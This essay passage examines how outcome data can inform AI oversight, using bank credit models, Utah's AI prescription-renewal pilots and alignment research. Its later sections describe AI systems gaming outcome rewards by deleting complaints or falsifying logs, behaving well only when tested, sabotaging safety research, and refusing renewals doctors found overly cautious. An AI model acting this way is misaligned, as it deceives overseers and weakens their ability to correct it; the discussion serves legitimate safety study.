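Suppose a bank introduces a model in January 2025 that predicts default within a year. The loans it makes that December will not complete their first year until December 2026. If retraining and validation then take three months, the new version starts in March 2027 and may approve loans that run well into 2028. Borrowers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 therefore determines who gets a loan in 2027 and how risky it looks. If a recession begins in the middle of 2026, the data will combine behaviour from before and during the recession, and economic conditions may have changed again by the time the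 new model is in use.

A recession can also make the usual measures misleading. In this invented example, the bank makes 10,000 loans a year. It charges applicants more if its model flags them as risky, but still lends to them, so it sees every outcome.

| | Normal year | Recession, familiar defaulters | Recession, new kinds of defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters the model flagged | 300 | 600 | 400 |
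| Other borrowers it flagged | 950 | 900 | 900 |
| Precision (share of flagged loans that default) | 24% | 40% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second column, the model distinguishes defaulters from other borrowers as well as before, but its precision rises because defaults are more common. In the third, many people default who would have repaid in a normal year, such as well-paid workers whose industry has collapsed. The model misses most defaulters, but its precision is still higher than in the normal year, so a bank that tracked only precision would think the model had improved.

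Prati and de Faria therefore recommend monitoring sensitivity and specificity, which don't change merely because an outcome becomes more or less common. This would distinguish the second column from the third, but only once the bank knows who defaulted. Until then, the bank can watch unemployment and its customers' incomes, from which it can tell that there is a recession but not which kind.

The bank can get an earlier warning by comparing loans at the same age. If 2.5% of last year's loans had defaulted after three months and 4% of this year's have, the bank has learned nine months early that something has changed. It would still need to find out whether the cause was the economy, the model or a different group of applicants. It could start by checking whether the model flagged this year's early defaulters as often as last year's.

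The bank could also run the new model on applications from before an earlier recession, because it already knows which of those borrowers repaid. That takes days instead of a year. The test covers only people the bank lent to at the time, and the next recession may hit different industries, but it is still better than assuming that a model tested in good years will work in a recession.

### When evidence about an old model carries over

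The tightest deadline for outcome data is often the model's replacement. If a company updates its model every three months and outcomes take two years, it will have released eight more versions by the time the first results arrive. When the MASAI and Kenyan trials reported their results, newer versions of the models they tested already existed. Such results are still useful if the old and new versions are similar in the ways that affect the outcome.

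For yes-or-no judgements, a clinic can run the old and new versions on the same cases to partly check whether the old version's error rate still applies, without any new outcomes. If their answers differ in 0.5% of cases, their error rates on the full set can't differ by more than 0.5 percentage points. So if the old version was wrong 2% of the time, the new one is wrong between 1.5% and 2.5% of the time. If their answers differ in 10% of cases, the new version's error rate could be between 0% and 12%, and the old result is of little use.

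The clinic then needs outcomes only for the cases where the versions disagree, because in the other cases they are right or wrong together. Similar totals don't show that the versions agree, because two versions could each catch 45% of interval cancers but not the same ones.

This calculation works best for a model that reads a scan and gives a verdict. It doesn't work for a chatbot whose questions change what the patient tells it, because nobody can replay the conversation with a different question. It also assumes that users will treat the new version's answers as they treated the old version's.

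A trial's most lasting finding is sometimes about the people who receive the AI's advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often rejected all or part of advice that experts considered sound. That finding probably applies to newer models too, since even better advice may achieve little if clinicians keep rejecting it. The finding that the tool had no clear effect on patients may not apply to a newer model, particularly if clinicians are more willing to follow its advice.

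Evidence carries over least when the model's role changes. A trial of an AI that advises a doctor is weak evidence about an AI that prescribes by itself, even if both use the same underlying model.

### Slowing the release to match the feedback

If outcomes can't arrive sooner, a company can release the system more slowly. The harm formula then gives a limit on use:

uses per day = tolerable harm ÷ (added harm per use × latency in days)

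Suppose the overseers of the chatbot in the earlier example would accept at most five injuries before detection. They could allow about 35,700 conversations a day with a latency of 14 days, but only 685 with a latency of two years. In reality, nobody knows the added harm in advance, so the overseers would have to assume a plausible worst case.

Utah is trying a version of this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. The state can temporarily suspend a rule so that a company can test a product under supervision. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay Doctronic $4 to have its AI renew a prescription for any of about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Legion Health may use an AI that renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health may use one that issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. In each pilot, doctors check less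 of the AI's work as it handles more cases.

| Pilot | Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews it afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | Random samples |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000, over 99% required | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Weekly samples |

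The Legion figures come from a fact sheet by the Utah Office of AI Policy, and the Nolla figures from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a looser account of the later stages, with weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%. The state also requires at least 95% agreement before the AI can prescribe without prior approval, and no missed "hard stops", cases such as pregnancy that the software must refuse.

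The harder a mistake is to undo, the less willing the state is to allow a pilot, so it has excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients. Acne creams suit a pilot well because a poor choice does limited damage and the patient can see within a few months whether the treatment has worked.

Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to leave the first stage, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. This is an improvement, because a good record on common drugs could have hidden mistakes on rarer ones. The state also removed two medicines from the list, including flecainide, which increased deaths in the heart-rhythm trial described earlier.

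Even so, the quotas can reveal only common errors. If doctors find no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If they find none in 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 renewals and find no dangerous mistakes. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

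The quotas also depend on doctors' agreement, not on what happened to patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed any renewal that the first did not approve, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved.

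The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic note that public documents don't show whether the system has access to the results. If it doesn't, a doctor who sees only the AI's summary may approve the same unsuitable dose as the AI.

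Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew a prescription overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may spare patients needless appointments, which usually just waste time, but a wrong renewal can injure someone. An adjustment that improves overall agreement with doctors could therefore still increase harm. The adjusted system is also a new version, and part of its good record comes from the more cautious version before it.

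In 13 of the renewals that reviewers checked, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern, according to Nonalgorithmic. The company reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

Measured outcomes play a smaller part in the pilot. In an update about three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that most outcome measures would wait for later phases, once safety was better established. Starting with agreement between the AI and doctors is reasonable, because doctors can measure it within days. But if agreement alone decides when review loosens, the AI will gain independence before anyone has measured its effect on patients.

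The state requires a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription in advance. This should work for a same-day allergic reaction. It is much less likely to work for a stroke months after an unsuitable renewal, because the patient's hospital may never connect the two. Phoning a random sample of patients, as the Kenyan researchers did, would find some unreported cases.

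Critics object to the loosening of human review. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Checking a fixed percentage of an AI's decisions detects faults faster in a larger system, but more people may be harmed first. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month, a fault makes one in 200 of them unsafe, and doctors check a random 10%. They would see an unsafe renewal about once every two months, by which time ten patients would have received one. If the AI handled 100,000 a month, the first month's sample would include about 50 unsafe renewals, but 500 patients would have received one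 by then. To limit the number harmed, the state would have to shorten the time between reviews as the system grows, or cap its growth.

Each pilot can run for a year, and the state can extend it by a year at most twice, for a maximum of three years. That is long enough to compare patients' blood pressure, missed doses and hospital visits with those of similar patients who renew through a doctor, if the state collects those figures from the start. With this few patients, it is probably too short to learn whether automatic renewal prevents or causes strokes.

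## Whether measured outcomes can anchor oversight of more capable AI

Utah's doctors can check an AI's prescription renewals because they know how to renew a prescription. When an AI's work goes beyond what its overseers understand, their approval is weaker evidence that the work is good. Some people hope that measured outcomes can fill the gap. Their argument has three steps:

1. As AI systems become more capable than their overseers, the overseers' judgements of their work become less reliable.
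2. A measured outcome does not depend on whether an overseer understands the work.
3. So measured outcomes can anchor oversight where judgement fails.

There is a much stronger case for using measured outcomes to check overseers' other methods than for relying on outcomes alone to determine whether a system is safe. Outcomes provide a limited number of known answers against which overseers can test those methods.

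### Why judgement may fail

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the researcher Jan Leike argues that AI keeps improving while people's ability to reliably evaluate difficult tasks does not. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic similarly argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that people overseeing a system smarter than themselves may miss problems too subtle for them, so they have no reliable answer to correct it with. At the time, people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts. Models have become much more capable since then.

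*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is predicting from laboratory tests how an AI will behave once millions of people use it. Training a model on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest, so the model's errors on such tasks become harder to find.

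Suppose an AI's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in all. If training eliminates as many errors of each type as the reviewers caught, 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The same reviewers would now catch only 12 or 13 of those 45. Judging by the errors they caught, they would think errors had fallen by 77%, when the true figure was 55%.

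The first step of the argument doesn't hold for every task, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a completed one in a minute. Judgement is most likely to fail where checking the work takes as much understanding as doing it.

### What an outcome adds

Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of experts being wrong for a long time. In 1887, Michelson and Morley ran an experiment that they expected to detect the aether, but they found no sign of it. Their instrument gave the right result even though nobody had the right theory, which supports the second step of the argument. But physicists abandoned the aether only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so they still needed judgement to work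 out what the result meant.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, applies the same idea to training. It argues that a model rewarded for actions that experts approve of can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the model for results, such as whether a person enjoyed a cake, which the person can judge without understanding the recipe. But somebody still has to decide that enjoyment is the right thing to measure, and a capable system may find ways to influence the measurement.

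Hubinger compares overseeing very capable AI to the way science advances, since scientists often establish things that nobody knew beforehand. He names four ways people do this and a counterpart to each in AI training.

| How people make progress | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| They test ideas on experiments and practical problems | Reward the model for measured results |
| They review each other's work | Reward the model for satisfying a grader or winning a debate |
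| They work on a problem in good faith for years and share what they find | Let the model work on a problem at length, then train it on what it learned |
| They bet on ideas in markets | Train models to forecast, and reward ideas that change the forecasts |

Hubinger is sceptical of relying on peer review. It works in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but in several other sciences researchers learned to produce publishable results that later studies could not reproduce. He thinks most good science comes from people who want to solve a problem, not from people who want to please reviewers. An AI trained to satisfy a grader resembles the people who want to please reviewers.

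The comparison also counts against the strong version of the anchoring argument. Hubinger thinks outcomes are very important, but notes that many fields progress for long periods without new experiments, and that philosophy progresses without any. Rewarding people for outcomes also encourages them to make discoveries but not to share them. He points out that AI companies learn a great deal that they never publish. An AI rewarded only for results would likewise have no particular reason to explain to its overseers how it got them.

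### When no outcome arrives in time

Many important judgements can't be checked against outcomes in time for the check to be useful. A government that asks an AI for a thirty-year energy strategy can't wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was good, and no measurement will settle whether it was fair to future generations.

Overseers can sometimes break such a judgement into parts and test some of them. The energy strategy will depend on predictions about next year's battery prices and electricity demand, and an AI that gets those badly wrong deserves less trust about the rest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research that people completed after its training data ends. The testers already know results that the model hasn't seen, so they can check its judgement without waiting. But few such results exist for a newly trained model, and neither method can test judgements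 about fairness.

A more serious difficulty is that some failures become visible only when it is too late to undo them. Bowkis and colleagues consider a company that uses AI to research whether its next AI is safe. If the research is wrong and the company releases a dangerous system, it may discover the mistake only after a catastrophe.

One reply is that small failures usually come before large ones, and engineers learn from them, as they do when a bridge falls. That is a good reason to release systems gradually. Hubinger answers that a model doesn't need to be able to cause a catastrophe by itself. If it helps design its successor, it could sabotage the safety research and leave the harm to a more capable model, so the small failures might never appear.

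Hubinger proposes building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. Because the researchers know about the fault, they can measure quickly and at little risk whether their methods detect or remove it. If a method detects 50 out of 50 planted faults, it probably misses fewer than 6% of faults of that kind. But faults that arise by accident may be of a different kind, in which case the 6% estimate would not apply to them.

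### When a good outcome misleads

Overseers will want to use results from tasks they can measure to decide whether to trust a system on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. The model may learn a lot about what makes models honest, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it will learn to predict the results of bad tests. According to Hubinger, models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so they may behave well only on the tasks that people measure.

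The best response is to test how well performance carries over from some tasks to others. Overseers could set aside some measurable tasks, predict the model's performance on them from its performance on the rest, and check the predictions. If the predictions are wrong, overseers shouldn't rely on similar predictions for tasks they can't measure. If the predictions are right, the evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment included only measurable tasks. The bank in an earlier section had a similar problem, because it knew the outcomes only of loans it had approved.

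Outcomes can also mislead when they are measured too early. Suppose an investment firm tries 100 AI trading models. Ninety of them earn 5% a year. The other ten earn 8% in most years but lose 60% in a market crash, which happens about one year in ten, so their average return is 1.2%. If the firm keeps the ten models with the best results after one year, there is a 90% chance that it will keep the ten dangerous ones. It would then have selected the worst models even though the measurements were accurate and independent of the models.

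The firm could test the models on data from past crashes, or wait longer before it gives any of them much money. It could also penalise the models for later losses, but extending the period over which a model is judged on its results may create a new problem.

### Judging the process or the result

A comment on Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* describes two ways a company could train an AI to write good code. With process-based feedback, reviewers read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and judge the work without running it. With outcome-based feedback, the company runs the code, monitors the computing resources it uses and sees what users say in the first hour.

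Companies find it extremely useful to run their engineers' code. The commenter argues that this matters more as the engineers get better and managers become less able to evaluate their decisions, which is the same argument made for anchoring AI oversight in measured outcomes.

But rewarding the AI for a good first hour also rewards it for making that hour look good, for example by writing software that deletes users' complaints or falsifies the logs. The company could find out weeks later, perhaps by phoning users, and train the AI not to do it again. The AI might then learn not to tamper with the evidence, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within a few weeks. Both lessons would produce the same behaviour in training, but the second would teach the AI to plan further ahead, when the company only wanted good code. The commenter put the chance that tampering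 would become a significant problem at 40% if developers continued with the methods of the time, but called this a wild guess.

Another participant objected that a company has every reason to stop this, because software that hides its faults costs it money, just as dishonest accounting does. Someone else replied that the company only needs the visible problem to go away, which more training may achieve without removing the cause. The objection is convincing for faults that eventually hurt the company, but weaker for faults that mostly hurt other people or that nobody discovers.

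A company could reduce the danger by keeping some of the late outcomes out of training and using them only to check the finished model. Training would then not have taught the AI to make those outcomes look good. The protection weakens if the company uses the same outcomes to choose between many versions, because the company would tend to choose the version whose faults were best hidden from that check.

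Process-based feedback avoids the problem by not rewarding later results. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the idea, credits it mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano, according to *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a version called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, an action gets credit for rewards that come later, so disabling a log today can be rewarded if tomorrow's log looks clean. Under MONA, the AI learns only from the reward for its present step, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be in future, so disabling the log brings no reward unless the overseer approves of it.

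Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, including two-step tasks for language models and a simple simulated world in which an agent could tamper with a sensor. MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced, even when the overseer could not detect it. The tasks were small and artificial, so the results are only a first indication that MONA would work for an AI running a business.

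Under MONA, the overseer has to judge a step without seeing what it leads to, so an AI that finds an excellent plan won't learn to follow it if no overseer recognises the plan as good. Silver and Sutton wanted to remove this limit. Process-based feedback makes an AI less likely to manipulate its measurements, but brings back the reliance on human judgement that measuring outcomes was supposed to reduce.

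Rewarding an AI for results seems reasonable when the task is short and the result is easy to verify, as when the AI is asked to make a program run faster. It is riskier when the AI acts in the world for months, because money and influence help with almost any long-term goal. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20% to 25% chance that extensive training of this kind would be catastrophic. In late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying possibility, though developers had done little such training by then.

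### Research that experiments can check

AI companies hope to use AI for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that some of this research is much easier to automate safely than the rest. The easiest work to evaluate has a number that should go up or down, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. Experimental science is harder to evaluate because someone has to interpret the results, but further experiments can test the predictions that follow from an interpretation. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that nobody can check by experiment or formal proof, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

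An idea can move from one category to another. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research in this sense.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to evaluate. AIs doing the research could run thousands of experiments, for example on whether people reach the right answer more often after hearing two AIs debate. Methods that do well on questions with known answers could then help people judge questions whose answers are unknown. Carlsmith thinks this might be feasible, though dangerous, even with an AI that wants to sabotage the research, since sabotage is easier to detect in work that others can test.

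This modest version of the anchoring argument puts the steps in a sensible order, but it is weakest at the last stage, where someone has to combine the experiments into a verdict on whether a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a new model safe. If each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about 10%. Every experiment may have been done correctly, and repeating them wouldn't reveal the false assumption. Carlsmith accepts that such a verdict is partly conceptual, but hopes that people can manage that part without much help from AI.

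Another worry is that AI will speed up work that is easy to check more than it speeds up safety research. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. Research that makes AI more capable has many convenient measures, such as benchmark scores. Suppose such research is 90% easily checked work and safety research is 50%, and AI does the easily checked part ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The time each project takes, as a share of what it took before, would be

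capability research: 0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19

safety research: 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55

Capability research would become about 5.3 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times, even though both had the same AI.

Carlsmith partly answers this worry by arguing that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve AI at hard-to-check work such as business strategy and product design. Safety research would benefit from the same improvements. But they may come too late if AI is already accelerating its own development. The worry is also a reason not to rely too heavily on measured outcomes, because a company that trusts AI only where outcomes are quick would apply it mostly to the work that already has the advantage.

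### Forecasts and markets

Hubinger is more enthusiastic about markets than about peer review, because markets can reward a good idea before its results arrive. An investor who expects a new drug to work will pay for it now. Forecasts could similarly let overseers reward a good AI judgement before its outcome is known.

Suppose an AI renews prescriptions, and a contract pays $1 if its patients have more strokes over the next five years than similar patients who see a doctor. The contract trades at 20 cents, which implies roughly a 20% chance of that outcome. A pharmacist notices that the AI ignores kidney tests, buys contracts at 20 cents and publishes the evidence. Within weeks, the price rises to 50 cents and the pharmacist sells, making 30 cents per contract. The overseers get a warning years before the strokes could show up in the statistics.

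The market gives people a reason to look for faults early and combines what different people know, but it doesn't create new evidence about strokes. The pharmacist could sell at 50 cents only because the buyer expected somebody to count the strokes in five years and pay out. If no contract ever paid out, traders would profit only by guessing what other traders would believe, and a market of AI forecasters with the same blind spots would be little better than a panel of AI judges.

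Overseers can settle just a random sample of the questions. Suppose they have 1,000 questions but can investigate only 50. They could choose the 50 at random after trading ends, pay $20 for each correct contract on those and pay nothing on the others. A correct contract would still be worth $1 on average, so traders would have a reason to take all 1,000 questions seriously. A researcher who designs such markets for AI suggested in reply to Hubinger that even a small flow of testable claims might keep AI forecasters from agreeing on a fiction, but had not yet tested this. The method requires that an investigation could have settled any of the 1,000 questions. If traders know that some can never be settled, they have no reason to be honest about those.

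Forecasts about decisions also suffer from selective labels. A health service choosing between two AI systems will use only one of them, so a forecaster could make a rival's system look dangerous and the prediction would never be tested. As with loans, sometimes choosing at random would prevent this, if both systems seem safe enough to try.

Without a market, overseers can still ask a forecasting model directly and judge it by its record. If its past probabilities were well calibrated, its next one deserves some trust. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing AI on sets of events that tend to happen together, which would show whether it wrongly treats ten related papers as independent. But a model that predicts next month's hospital admissions well may be poor at predicting a policy's effects thirty years from now, and overseers would have to wait thirty years to check.
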